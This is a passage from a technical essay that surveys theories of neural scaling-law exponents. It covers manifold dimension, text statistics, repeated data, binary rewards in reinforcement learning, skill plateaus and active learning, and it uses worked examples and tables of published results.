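Uneven frequencies, uneven learners and uneven curvatures can therefore all produce the same curve, which is why Novikov rejects attempts to infer a learner's inner workings from the curve's shape. Murre and Chessa proved that a perfectly known curve determines the distribution of rates, but that distribution shows only how much error disappears at each rate, not whether the parts are people, words or directions in a bowl. Real curves are also known only imperfectly, so different distributions can fit them, and six exponentials were enough to imitate a power law over a thousandfold range.

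The argument also weakens Novikov's own view that the shape mainly reflects how often situations occur. If differences between learners can produce the same shape, the shape is no better evidence about the environment than about the learner. Researchers need data other than the total to decide between the two explanations.

The most direct approach is to measure the parts separately, as Heathcote did with people and Schaeffer did with problems. For language models, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split the loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. These improvements fit the idea of discrete skills, but they don't show that frequency determines when a model learns each one. In other work the paper cites, models learned simple tasks before the tasks that combine them, which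 would mean that the order also depends on how skills build on each other. A researcher could test the role of frequency by comparing the order in which skills appear with how often the training text uses them. Differences between learners are easier to rule out, because they can't explain a power law that appears in the training of a single network.

Experiments can go further, because developers can change a network's training data. Novikov considers four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of what a learner will face in use. With 20 training examples in those proportions, the expected error is 2.4%. It falls to 0.3% if all four situations are equally common in training. With only two examples, the original proportions do better than equal ones, with an expected error of 42.5% compared with 56.2%, and leaving out the two rarest situations works best. In this model, a situation's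 rate of learning is its share of the training examples, so researchers can predict the effect of any change in the mixture and then test the prediction. If some situations were slow to learn because they were hard and not because they were rare, they would stay slow even when all four were equally common.

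## What sets the exponent in neural networks

The mechanisms in the last two sections can all produce a small exponent, but each depends on a constant that the theory doesn't determine, such as how rare cheap methods are or how heavy the tail of rare items is. If researchers estimate that constant from a learning curve, the theory fits the curve's exponent but could have fit many others. To predict the exponent, they have to measure the constant some other way, and they have done this for few theories. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still lists predicting scaling laws among ten open directions for the field.

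### Dividing a surface into pieces

An early attempt came from geometry. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but photographs of one face turning from side to side and up and down vary in only two independent ways. The number of independent ways in which data vary is their intrinsic dimension, d, and the data then lie on a d-dimensional surface. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a network finds this surface and uses its parameters to divide it into ever smaller pieces, with a simple prediction for each. The exponent follows in four steps:

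1. Cutting the surface into cubes of side s takes N = s^(−d) cubes. Halving s takes 2^d times as many cubes, and so about 2^d times as many parameters.
2. Many networks build their predictions from straight segments. A straight segment fitted to a smooth curve over a distance s misses it by an amount proportional to s².
3. Squared error is therefore proportional to s⁴. So is excess log loss, because it grows as the square of a small error in the predicted probabilities.
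4. Since s = N^(−1/d), the excess loss falls as N^(−4/d).

The exponent is therefore α ≈ 4/d. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to the amount of data, D. The distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent for a network with ample parameters also depends on 1/d.

The factor of 4 in the exponent is less certain than the 1/d. If the network's prediction is constant within each piece, the exponent for squared error is 2/d, and Bahri and colleagues prove only that the exponent is at least 1/d. Rohin Shah, summarising both papers in the Alignment Newsletter, argued for 2/d because the loss has zero slope at each training example. He withdrew the argument after a reader pointed out that fitting the value at a point gives no information about the true function's slope there.

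To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension d separately, inside trained networks, by comparing each data point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. High dimensions are hard to measure this way, because the second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first on a two-dimensional surface but only 1.4% further in 50 dimensions. When a random network with 2 to 19 inputs generated the data, 4/α matched the measured dimension almost exactly. Bahri and colleagues found the relation less clear for image classifiers on standard datasets.

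For language, the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for model size corresponds to a dimension of about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. They don't count this as a failure of the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent. If the task splits into independent parts, for example, a network can learn each part separately, and only the largest of their dimensions matters. But this means the theory hardly predicts the exponent: with d = 90 it allows any value above 0.044, so halving the loss could take six million times as many parameters or far fewer.

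Some later work doesn't attempt the test. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fits an exponent of 0.54 for the amount of data and infers from it a dimension of at least 4/0.54 ≈ 7.4. It doesn't measure the dimension a second way, so any exponent would have been consistent with the theory.

A different finding by Bahri and colleagues has held up better. Merging an image dataset's classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images or switching to another dataset changed it considerably. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels the network must predict. The exponent also depends on which resource is scarce. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that, in linear models, the exponent for the scarce resource depends on the data, while the exponents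 for plentiful resources are simpler, typically 1.

### An exponent computed from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to calculate a language model's exponent from measured properties of its training text. Its explanation is that a model with little training data can use only the last few words before the one it is predicting, because connections to earlier words can't yet be distinguished from coincidence. With more data, the model can use words further back.

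They measure two properties of the text, both in terms of tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads. One is the uncertainty about the next token when the previous n are known, H_n. It falls towards a limit H_∞, and the part above the limit shrinks as n^(−γ). The other is the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart, which shrinks as n^(−β). (This β is unrelated to the one in the Zipf formula.) The argument then runs:

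1. In a sample of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of a size proportional to 1/√P.
2. A real correlation at distance n stands out once n^(−β) exceeds that noise, which takes a number of tokens proportional to n^(2β).
3. With P tokens, the model can therefore look back over a distance n* proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
4. If it uses everything within that distance well, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains at n*, which is proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

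The exponent is α = γ/(2β), with nothing left to adjust. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this formula on TinyStories, which contains short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style networks from scratch on different amounts of each text. They checked that larger networks did no better, which meant that the amount of data was limiting performance. The GPT-2-style networks had between about 98 million and 600 million parameters.

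| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from uncertainty | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, from correlations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Measured on the 5 smallest amounts of text | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured on all the points fitted (12 and 8) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The theory also predicts the order in which a model learns to use context. Each context length n has its own learning curve, and these curves should coincide once the amount of text is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They did for most of the networks. For the LLaMA-style network on TinyStories, the curves coincided best with β at about 0.65, well outside the measured range. That value would imply an exponent of 0.25, but the network's overall learning curve was still consistent with an exponent of 0.185.

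This is by far the best match between a calculated and a measured exponent for language, but the calculation itself depends on a trained network. Nobody can count every possible context of ten tokens, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of the network trained on the most text. A developer would therefore have to pay for the most expensive training run before predicting the slope of the learning curve leading up to it. Other kinds of model, including one that only counts word sequences, gave the same γ, which supports treating it as a property of the text. On WikiText, the central estimate uses only three context lengths.

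The fits also don't subtract a floor from the loss. Both γ and the measured exponents describe how total loss falls over a limited range, so the test supports the link between context and data but doesn't establish a slope for the excess loss above the floor. On TinyStories, the measured exponent was already drifting down as the fit included more text. That would happen near a floor, but the networks' limited context could also cause it.

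The formula depends on one more assumption, that a model learns to use the context within its reach faster than its reach grows. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that it held. They expect it to fail in shallow networks, whose learning curves would then be flatter than the formula implies.

### Power-law loss without power-law data

Cagnetta's formula, like Hutter's β/(1+β) and the quantization model, derives a power law in the loss from power laws in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether power laws in the data are necessary. They built a graph of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections placed at random, and generated walks that follow each available connection with equal probability. They then trained a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models)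 to predict the next node in a walk. All the nodes have roughly the same number of connections, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially, so neither follows a power law.

The loss still followed a power law above a floor. The best exponential fits had a mean squared error about 24 times that of the best power-law fits for loss against the amount of data, and about 7 times for loss against model size. Barkeshli and colleagues then trained networks on data increasingly close to real language, starting with sequences that reproduce only how often one token follows another in web text, then text generated by small transformers, and finally the web text itself.

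| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Token pairs from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

So a power-law loss does not require power-law data. We would expect a power law rather than an exponential for this task, because the graph has a fixed number of connections to learn. Counting how often the walker takes each one gives an excess loss proportional to 1/D, the usual result for a finite number of parameters. The network learned more slowly than counting would, with an exponent of 0.75, and this difference needs explaining.

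The experiment also doesn't show that language gets its power law in the same way as the graph. Richer text roughly halved the exponent for model size, so the structure of the data does affect the slope. The exponent for the amount of data barely changed after the first step away from the graph, but even the token pairs had roughly power-law frequencies. However, a graph that does contain power laws, because a few of its nodes have very many connections, gave results much like those of the purely random graph.

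### Which exponent needs explaining

Barkeshli and colleagues also show that leaving the floor out of the formula nearly halved the exponent for model size in the Pythia models, and they warn that the error can exceed a factor of two. Published exponents for the amount of text also differ by more than a factor of two. The table includes two fits to Chinchilla, a set of 2022 training runs that Google DeepMind used to work out how to divide computation between model size and data.

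| Fit for language models | Floor in the formula | Exponent for amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | No | 0.095 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | No | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | Yes | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, later fit to reconstructed data | Yes | 0.37 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two-layer networks | Yes | 0.51 |

The texts and networks also differ, so the floor doesn't account for the whole range. But some published fits agree with a theory that predicts 0.19, and others agree with one that predicts 1/3. A thousandfold increase in data leaves 28% of the excess loss if the exponent is 0.185, 10% if it is 1/3 and 3% if it is 0.5.

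### Fixed exponents and varying coefficients

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take the view furthest from Cagnetta's. They propose that the exponents are the same for all current language models, whatever the text, and that data and design change only the coefficients, which set the height of each curve. Their formula for the excess loss has three terms:

- Training time, with exponent 1/3. A network turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a function called softmax. When one token is nearly certain, the signal that drives further learning fades as the loss falls. An exponent of 1/3 means that the speed of improvement falls as the fourth power of this part of the loss.
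- Width, with exponent 1. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, and the interference between them shrinks in inverse proportion to its width.
- Depth, with exponent 1. Many layers make similar small corrections, and averaging over more of them reduces the error.

The exponents for other resources follow from these. The number of parameters, N, is roughly 12 × width² × depth. At the best shape, depth grows in proportion to width, so N grows as the cube of width and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). Training on fresh text makes the amount of data roughly proportional to training time, so the exponent for data is also 1/3. Computation is proportional to parameters times data, and the best plan increases both by the same factor. The excess loss therefore falls as computation to the power −1/6, and halving it takes 8 times the parameters and 8 times the data,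 or 64 times the computation.

The evidence for a universal exponent is strongest for training time. When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models. For width and depth, they mostly fixed the exponents and fitted the coefficients, in one case fitting three constants to six models. The formula also fit the Chinchilla and Farseer models, but a good fit with a fixed exponent doesn't rule out nearby exponents. Liu and Gore call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification.

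The theory does make the risky prediction that changing the text should not change the exponents. Barkeshli's results count against it, since the exponent for model size fell by half as the text became richer, and the exponent for the amount of web text was about 0.5. Those networks had only two layers and used at most 100 tokens of context, so the theory may not apply to them. Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta's smaller exponents describe early training, before the model's predictions become sharply peaked. Part of the difference may arise because Liu and Gore subtract the floor and Cagnetta and colleagues do not.

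### A frontier moving through rare patterns

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, return to Zipf frequencies and try to derive every exponent from them. As in Hutter's model, a task consists of independent patterns, with the frequency of the k-th most common proportional to k^(−s), and the excess loss is the total frequency of those not yet learned. The frontier is the rank at which the learned patterns end, and the loss is proportional to that rank to the power −(s−1). Each resource moves the frontier at its own rate:

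| Scarce resource | Rank of the frontier | Exponent of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | N^g | g × (s−1) |
| Examples, D | D^(1/s) | (s−1)/s |
| Training steps, τ | τ^(1/(s×b)) | (s−1)/(s×b) |

The constant g, which is at most 1, measures how efficiently a network turns parameters into learned patterns, and b measures how strongly training favours common patterns over rare ones. The row for examples repeats the β/(1+β) formula. Including g allows the exponent for model size to be smaller than the exponent for data, which is impossible in the quantization model. But it also gives the framework three constants for three exponents, so the framework can match almost any set of measurements.

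Zou and colleagues derive from simplified deep networks that b is at least 2, so the exponent for steps must stay below 1/2. Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/3 is within this limit, but Kaplan and colleagues' 0.76 is above it. Zou and colleagues' own experiments used an artificial task with 1,000 tokens whose Zipf frequencies they set themselves. The frontier moved as predicted, and b was 2.03. This confirms the mathematics, but it cannot show that language consists of such patterns.

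The frontier theory may also explain why two teams gave different advice. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra computation on larger models, while the Chinchilla team recommended increasing model size and data equally. In the frontier theory, the loss depends on whichever resource is scarcest, so Kaplan's advice suits developers who have unlimited data but few training steps, and Chinchilla's suits those who are short of data. Barkeshli and colleagues attribute the difference to how parameters are counted, which is a simpler explanation and has direct evidence. In their two-layer networks, they got one recommendation when they counted the parameters that store the vocabulary and the other when they didn't.

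### Why natural data have structure at every scale

Zipf frequencies and slowly fading correlations still need explaining themselves. The machine-learning researcher Beren argued in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) that scaling laws are mainly a property of datasets, not of networks. If we find the direction in which a natural dataset varies most, then the next, and so on, the variation along each direction falls as a power of its rank. Linear networks learn these directions from largest to smallest, and Beren conjectures that other networks do much the same. For linear models, Bahri and colleagues show that if the variation falls as rank^(−(1+α)), the excess loss falls as a power law with exponent α in both the amount of data and the number of parameters.

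Beren attributes the pattern itself to hierarchy. Books contain chapters, which contain paragraphs and sentences, and animals fall into ever finer groups. Each level down has many times more distinctions to learn, but each distinction comes up correspondingly less often. These effects nearly cancel, so learning a whole level helps a learner about as much as learning the one above it.

Suppose each feature splits into b finer ones, and each level carries r times as much useful information as the level above. After learning j levels, a network has learned roughly b^j features, and the information it still lacks is proportional to r^j. The excess loss therefore falls as a power of the number of features learned, with exponent ln(1/r)/ln b. With b = 10 and r = 0.8, the exponent is about 0.1. If r were close to zero, a few coarse features would be enough and learning would soon finish. If r were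 above 1, nearly all the information would lie in details too fine to learn, and the data would look like noise.

Hierarchy makes a power law plausible but doesn't predict its slope, because r is another constant that has to be measured. The argument also needs r to be the same at every level, which is the assumption of proportional progress applied to the world instead of the learner.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), also by Beren, adds that the learning curve reflects the structure in the data when nothing else limits the learner. The training objective must reward learning everything predictable in the data, as predicting the next token does. The network must be able to represent that structure and remain numerically stable as it grows. The training method must keep reducing the loss, which older methods often failed to do, and the computing infrastructure must handle the scale.

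This would explain why quite different networks have similar exponents, and why just enlarging earlier networks didn't always work. But the theory is hard to refute, because Beren can attribute any departure from the power law to a bottleneck. Beren presents the account as largely a practitioner's impression, and claims strict scaling laws only for loss on a fixed mixture of text.

### How far each line should run

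In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, a power law with a smaller exponent also holds over a wider range of model sizes. Suppose the pieces can shrink to a tenth of their width before noise in the data stops the improvement. This takes 100 times as many parameters with d = 2, and 10^50 times as many with d = 50. In their experiments with random networks, the logarithm of the largest model size that still followed the power law grew roughly in proportion to d. They also describe how improvement could slow before noise stops it. A surface may be like a pancake, which looks two-dimensional until the pieces are smaller than its thickness. Beyond that point, d is larger and progress is slower.

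In Zou and colleagues' account, the supply of rare patterns never runs out, so the line bends only where a different resource becomes the scarcest. Beren expects the line to end on a fixed dataset once the network is large enough to memorise all of it, though with endless fresh data from the same source it could in theory continue for ever.

Cagnetta's theory is the most specific about how far the power law should extend. It should hold until the distance over which a model can use earlier text reaches the length of its context window. In the experiments, that distance was a few tens of tokens, and doubling it takes about three and a half times as much training text. Going from 30 tokens to 100,000, a length current models can handle, would take a few million times as much. But correlations in WikiText fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent may change just past the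 range Cagnetta and colleagues tested.

Liu and Gore expect the exponent of 1/3 to last as long as models use softmax and the next token is often nearly certain. They also argue that training is limited by the number of steps rather than the amount of text, so a developer might keep lowering the loss along the same power law by reusing a dataset that is large and varied enough. In Cagnetta's account, a second pass over the same text cannot help a model distinguish a weak long-range correlation from noise, because the noise depends on how much different text the model has seen. Training on repeated text could therefore help decide between the two theories.

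## When equal information or proportional progress fails

Examples don't add equal information when new ones partly duplicate old ones, as with repeated text, or when how much a learner gets from an attempt at a task depends on how good it already is. Progress stops being proportional when the supply of rare things to learn runs out, or when the learner gains skills in jumps. Some of these failures bend the line on a log-log plot, which gives a forecaster some warning, but others change its slope and leave it straight.

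### Overlapping examples

Suppose that the scale weighing the parcel has a small error of its own, the same in every reading. Any two readings then have a correlation, ρ. If each reading has variance σ², the variance of the sum of n readings is n × σ², plus ρ × σ² for each of the n × (n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)/n

For independent readings it would be σ²/n. The correlated readings are therefore worth a smaller number of independent ones:

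effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

However large n becomes, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. The table uses a standard deviation of 20 grams and a correlation of 0.01.

| Readings n | Effective number | Typical error (grams) | Typical error if independent (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

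This correlation is too small to notice in ten readings, but because of it, readings after the first thousand add almost nothing. On log-log axes, the curve follows the usual line until n approaches 1/ρ, then flattens at 2 grams. Using more scales would lower this apparent error floor. If the scales' own errors are independent, ten readings on each of ten scales have an effective number of 92, compared with 50 for a hundred readings on one scale.

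Correlation that fades slowly is harder to detect. If readings d places apart have a correlation proportional to d^(−θ), with θ between 0 and 1, the variance of the average of n readings falls as n^(−θ) instead of 1/n. On a log-log plot, this is still a straight line, but a less steep one, so you can't tell from the curve alone that the examples carry overlapping information.

### Repeated data

Developers usually predict a language model's loss with a formula from the Chinchilla runs. Here F is the floor, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text:

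L = F + A/N^α + B/D^β

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out three structural failures in this formula:

- As D approaches zero, the predicted loss grows without limit, although a model that has learned nothing has a finite loss.
- For a given D, a larger model always does better. In practice, a network that is much too large for its data can overfit, which means that it memorises the training examples and does worse on new ones.
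- D stands both for the number of different examples and for the number processed, so the formula can't describe training that goes through the same text several times.

Their replacement separates the two meanings of D. T counts every example the network processes, including repeats, and D counts each example once:

L = F + (L₀ − F) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats. The three terms of h represent too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. When h is small, the loss above F is almost proportional to h, which gives the usual power laws.

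More passes over the same text reduce only the middle term, so they cannot lower the limit set by the other two. The best model size for that amount of text minimises the sum of those two terms. At that size, the part of the limit above F falls as D^(−αδ/(α+γ)). With the constants in Bryant and Liu's worked example, some of which are only illustrative, this exponent is about 0.40, so doubling the amount of different text would lower that part by about a quarter.

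Bryant and Liu fitted their formula and five older ones to nine sets of training runs, leaving out either the runs that used the most compute or those that used the most data. Their formula best predicted the losses of the omitted runs in 16 of the 18 tests. For the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, its typical error was 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the standard formula. The results are less clear for language models trained on the same text more than once, which only two of the nine sets covered. In one set, the new formula predicted best in both tests. In the other, which used TinyStories, three older formulas did better on the runs that used the most compute, and the best of them had less than half the new formula's error.

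Overfitting shows up as a training loss that keeps falling while the loss on held-out text stalls or rises. Bryant and Liu's curves use only the lowest held-out loss in each run, so a forecaster would have to look at the individual runs to see any later rise.

### One verdict per attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and training makes the behaviour that earned a good score more likely. Developers use it after pretraining, often on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. If the check gives only a pass or a fail, and the model passes with probability p, the verdict carries at most this many bits on average:

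H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of passing, p | Most information per attempt (bits) | Chance that eight attempts all get the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% |

The information per attempt is highest when the model passes half the time, and it is as low at a 99% pass rate as at 1%. The last column matters because common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, and the comparison is useless if every attempt gets the same verdict.

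*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared a pass-or-fail reward with one that gives partial credit for each proof requirement a program meets. Both models trained for the same number of steps, with the same number of attempts per step. On writing code, the model with partial credit reached 93.5% and the pass-or-fail model 71.0%. On repairing the annotations that a proof checker needs, partial credit led by only 76.7% to 75.2%. The paper's explanation is that partial credit can still rank a group of attempts when all of them fail.

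Early attempts can be uninformative, so slow early progress is to be expected. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve, with computation on a logarithmic axis, fits scores more reliably than a power law. *EdgeBench* fitted the same curve to agents' scores, but used time instead of computation. Bryant and Liu's h/(1 + h) also takes this form if the amount of training is the only limit. The curve approaches a power law only well past the computation that achieves half the possible gain, and is much flatter before that. A power law fitted across both stretches of one run predicted a final score of 100%, but the real score levelled off near 65%. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most developers with limited computation stop long before the plateau, while the score is still rising roughly with the logarithm of computation.

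### Whether scarce information flattens the curve

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model can learn from in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a trained model can already predict much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, which provides at most one bit. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For long tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower again.

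Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and don't measure what it does learn. Partial credit could raise the limit, and some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Similarly, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that picking the best of eight finished training runs conveys at most 3 bits, but the difference in score can be large. The model may also need little information. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning changes a model's choices at relatively few tokens and that a small set of added parameters can capture the change. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), it is still unclear when training needs richer feedback than pass-or-fail rewards.

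Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the slope from OpenAI's published charts. A gain that takes 100 times more computation when the model is answering takes about 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. Combining this with other estimates, Ord concludes that matching the benefit of 100 times more pretraining would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. That is three times as far on a logarithmic axis, so the slope is a third as steep as for pretraining. Ord writes that this poor scaling fits with how little information the training provides.

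A reader of the online version, *How well does RL scale*, replied that the explanation contains a mathematical error. Suppose that a score rises by s points for each tenfold increase in computation, and that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining for the same information. Its score at any given amount of computation is then 4 × s points lower, but another tenfold increase still adds s points, so the slope is unchanged. The slope is lower only if the information per unit of computation falls faster during reinforcement learning than during pretraining.

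Ord agreed, and the discussion turned to whether it does fall faster. The clearest reason to think it does is that attempts get longer during training. While DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, was being trained, its average answer grew roughly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total computation grows as the square of that number. A hundred times more computation then allows only ten times more attempts, which halves the slope. Ord's factor of three is larger, so longer attempts explain only part of the difference.

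The reply is right about the mathematics, and forecasters can use it to decide what to measure. They have good reason to expect a flatter line if attempts keep getting longer, or if every attempt gets the same verdict on a growing share of problems, but not if the information per token is low but steady. Developers can reduce the share of problems with identical verdicts by choosing ones that the model solves about half the time, although harder problems tend to need longer attempts.

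### When the tail ends

Proportional progress can fail even if every example is informative. Hutter's learner, which masters each situation the first time it appears, has an error of about 0.69/√n after n examples if there are infinitely many situations with frequencies proportional to 1/k². If there are only 10,000 situations, the rarest appears about once in 160 million examples. When n is far larger than that, the learner has seen nearly every situation, and the error falls exponentially because there are no rarer situations left to sustain the power law.

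A limit on the learner has the opposite effect. Suppose there are endlessly many situations but the learner has room for only the 10,000 most common. Errors on the rest then keep its error rate from falling below about 61 per million. The table shows errors per million for all three cases.

| Examples n | No limit | Only 10,000 situations exist | Room for only 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,910 | 6,850 | 6,910 |
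| 1 million | 691 | 630 | 691 |
| 10 million | 219 | 159 | 220 |
| 100 million | 69 | 19 | 79 |
| 1 billion | 22 | 0.01 | 61 |

Both limits break the line at about the same point. When only 10,000 situations exist, the line bends down, and there is some warning because the exponent has already risen from 0.50 to 0.55 at a million examples and to 0.68 at ten million. When the learner runs out of room, the line bends up with little warning, since the exponent is still 0.49 at ten million examples.

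Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive a general condition for the second case. If the kth skill's frequency is proportional to k^(−(1+β)) and the model has room for N skills, the power law in the number of examples holds only while that number is far below N^(1+β). With β = 1 and N = 10,000, the limit is on the order of 100 million examples, and doubling N would then quadruple it.

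A floor also changes the slope long before the curve looks flat. If the excess error, E, falls with exponent α above a floor F, the slope of total error on log-log axes is α × E/(E + F). For the 80% curve with a starting excess of 100 and a floor of 10, the measured exponent is 0.29 at the first unit, 0.17 after a thousand units and 0.03 after a million. The floor is hard to estimate, and a steadily falling slope doesn't prove that one exists, since Muth's search also slows down this way when costs are lognormal.

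### Plateaus and jumps

So far, every part of the error has shrunk smoothly or disappeared at a single encounter. In some networks, however, a skill barely improves for a long time and then appears quickly. Nam and colleagues study this with strings of zeros and ones. One part of each string identifies which skill to use. Each skill is to report whether three particular positions in the other part contain an odd or even number of ones, and the network must learn which positions matter.

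In their simplified model, the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters. Each parameter grows faster when the other is larger, so growth from a tiny start is slow and then accelerates. If skill k has frequency p_k and starts at a fraction r of its full strength, its strength after training time t is:

strength = 1/(1 + (1/r − 1) × e^(−q × p_k × t))

The constant q depends on the learning rate and the size of the target. The skill reaches half strength when t = ln(1/r − 1)/(q × p_k). If it starts at a millionth of full strength, it stays below a tenth of full strength for the first 84% of that time.

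Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on five skills with frequencies proportional to k^(−1.6). In their simplified model, the fifth skill takes about 13 times as long to appear as the first, so the total loss falls in visible steps. They set one constant using a network trained on a single skill, and the model then predicted when the later skills would appear in the five-skill network. With thousands of skills, the steps merge into a power law, with exponent 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 for these frequencies.

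Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Neural Quadratic Forms* that this behaviour is not limited to one puzzle. When the weights are close to zero, as they often are early in training, many kinds of network layer reduce to the same quadratic formula. In the cases they can solve, the network learns features one after another, with longer plateaus between them when the starting weights are smaller. If the growth rate of the feature at rank k falls as k^(−u), the network learns roughly the first t^(1/u) features by time t. If the error that each feature removes falls as k^(−v), the error left from the unlearned features is proportional to t^(−(v−1)/u).

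Simulations with a thousand components followed the predicted slope until the components ran out. Another network, given raw input instead of features with power-law strengths, showed no power law. Ziyin and colleagues take this as evidence that power-law structure in the features is necessary, but one network is weak evidence. Barkeshli and colleagues also found power laws without power-law data, although they plotted loss against dataset size and model size instead of training time.

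The time a network takes to learn a skill need not be inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes an experiment in which a task ten times rarer than another took only about twice as long to learn. The paper attributes this to the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the network's parameters. A simplified version of the Adam optimizer moves every parameter by a fixed amount and uses the error only to choose the direction. The common task determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned it. The rare task then determines them, and the network learns it at full speed. With plain gradient descent, the delay does grow in proportion to rarity, and the full version of Adam falls between the two. If the network learned skills one after another, each in the same time, training steps would have the larger exponent of the Domino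 model.

On a plateau, the total loss gives almost no warning of the next drop, but the strength of the individual skill can give some. In Nam and colleagues' model, that strength grows exponentially from the start, so it rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis long before the loss moves. Researchers can use this only if they know which skill to look for and can measure it while it is still very weak.

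Some apparent jumps come from the choice of performance measure. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, note that the average score in a game need not change smoothly as a model grows. They replace each score with the least computation that any model in the same family needs to reach it. This lets them compare models of different sizes on a smooth scale. But the best performance for a given amount of computation then equals that amount by definition, so a straight line on a graph of one against the other is not evidence of a power law.

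### Choosing the examples

Progress can also be faster than a power law. Suppose an engineer wants to find the load at which a part breaks, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each test shows only whether one load breaks it. After n tests at random loads, the average width of the range still in doubt is 2/(n + 2). An engineer who always tests the middle of that range halves it each time. After twenty tests, random testing leaves an average of 9% of the original range, while halving leaves about a millionth. Each test at the middle gives a full bit of information, but as the range shrinks, most random tests fall outside it and reveal nothing. Machine-learning researchers call choosing tests in this way active learning.

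The power law comes back if the engineer can only choose from a stock of M random loads. After about log₂ M well-chosen tests, the engineer has learned all they can from the stock, but the range in doubt is still about 2/(M + 2). This range shrinks exponentially with the number of tests and as a power law with the size of the stock. Selection therefore helps most when examples are easy to collect but take a lot of work to label or a lot of compute to train on.

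Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to neural networks in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. In a simple model that they could solve, keeping only the most informative examples made the error fall exponentially with the number kept, provided they kept a smaller fraction as the dataset grew. Keeping hard examples worked best when data was plentiful, and keeping easy ones worked best when it was scarce. They also saw real image classifiers improve faster than a power law. However, most of the ten methods they compared for ranking examples on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, worked poorly.

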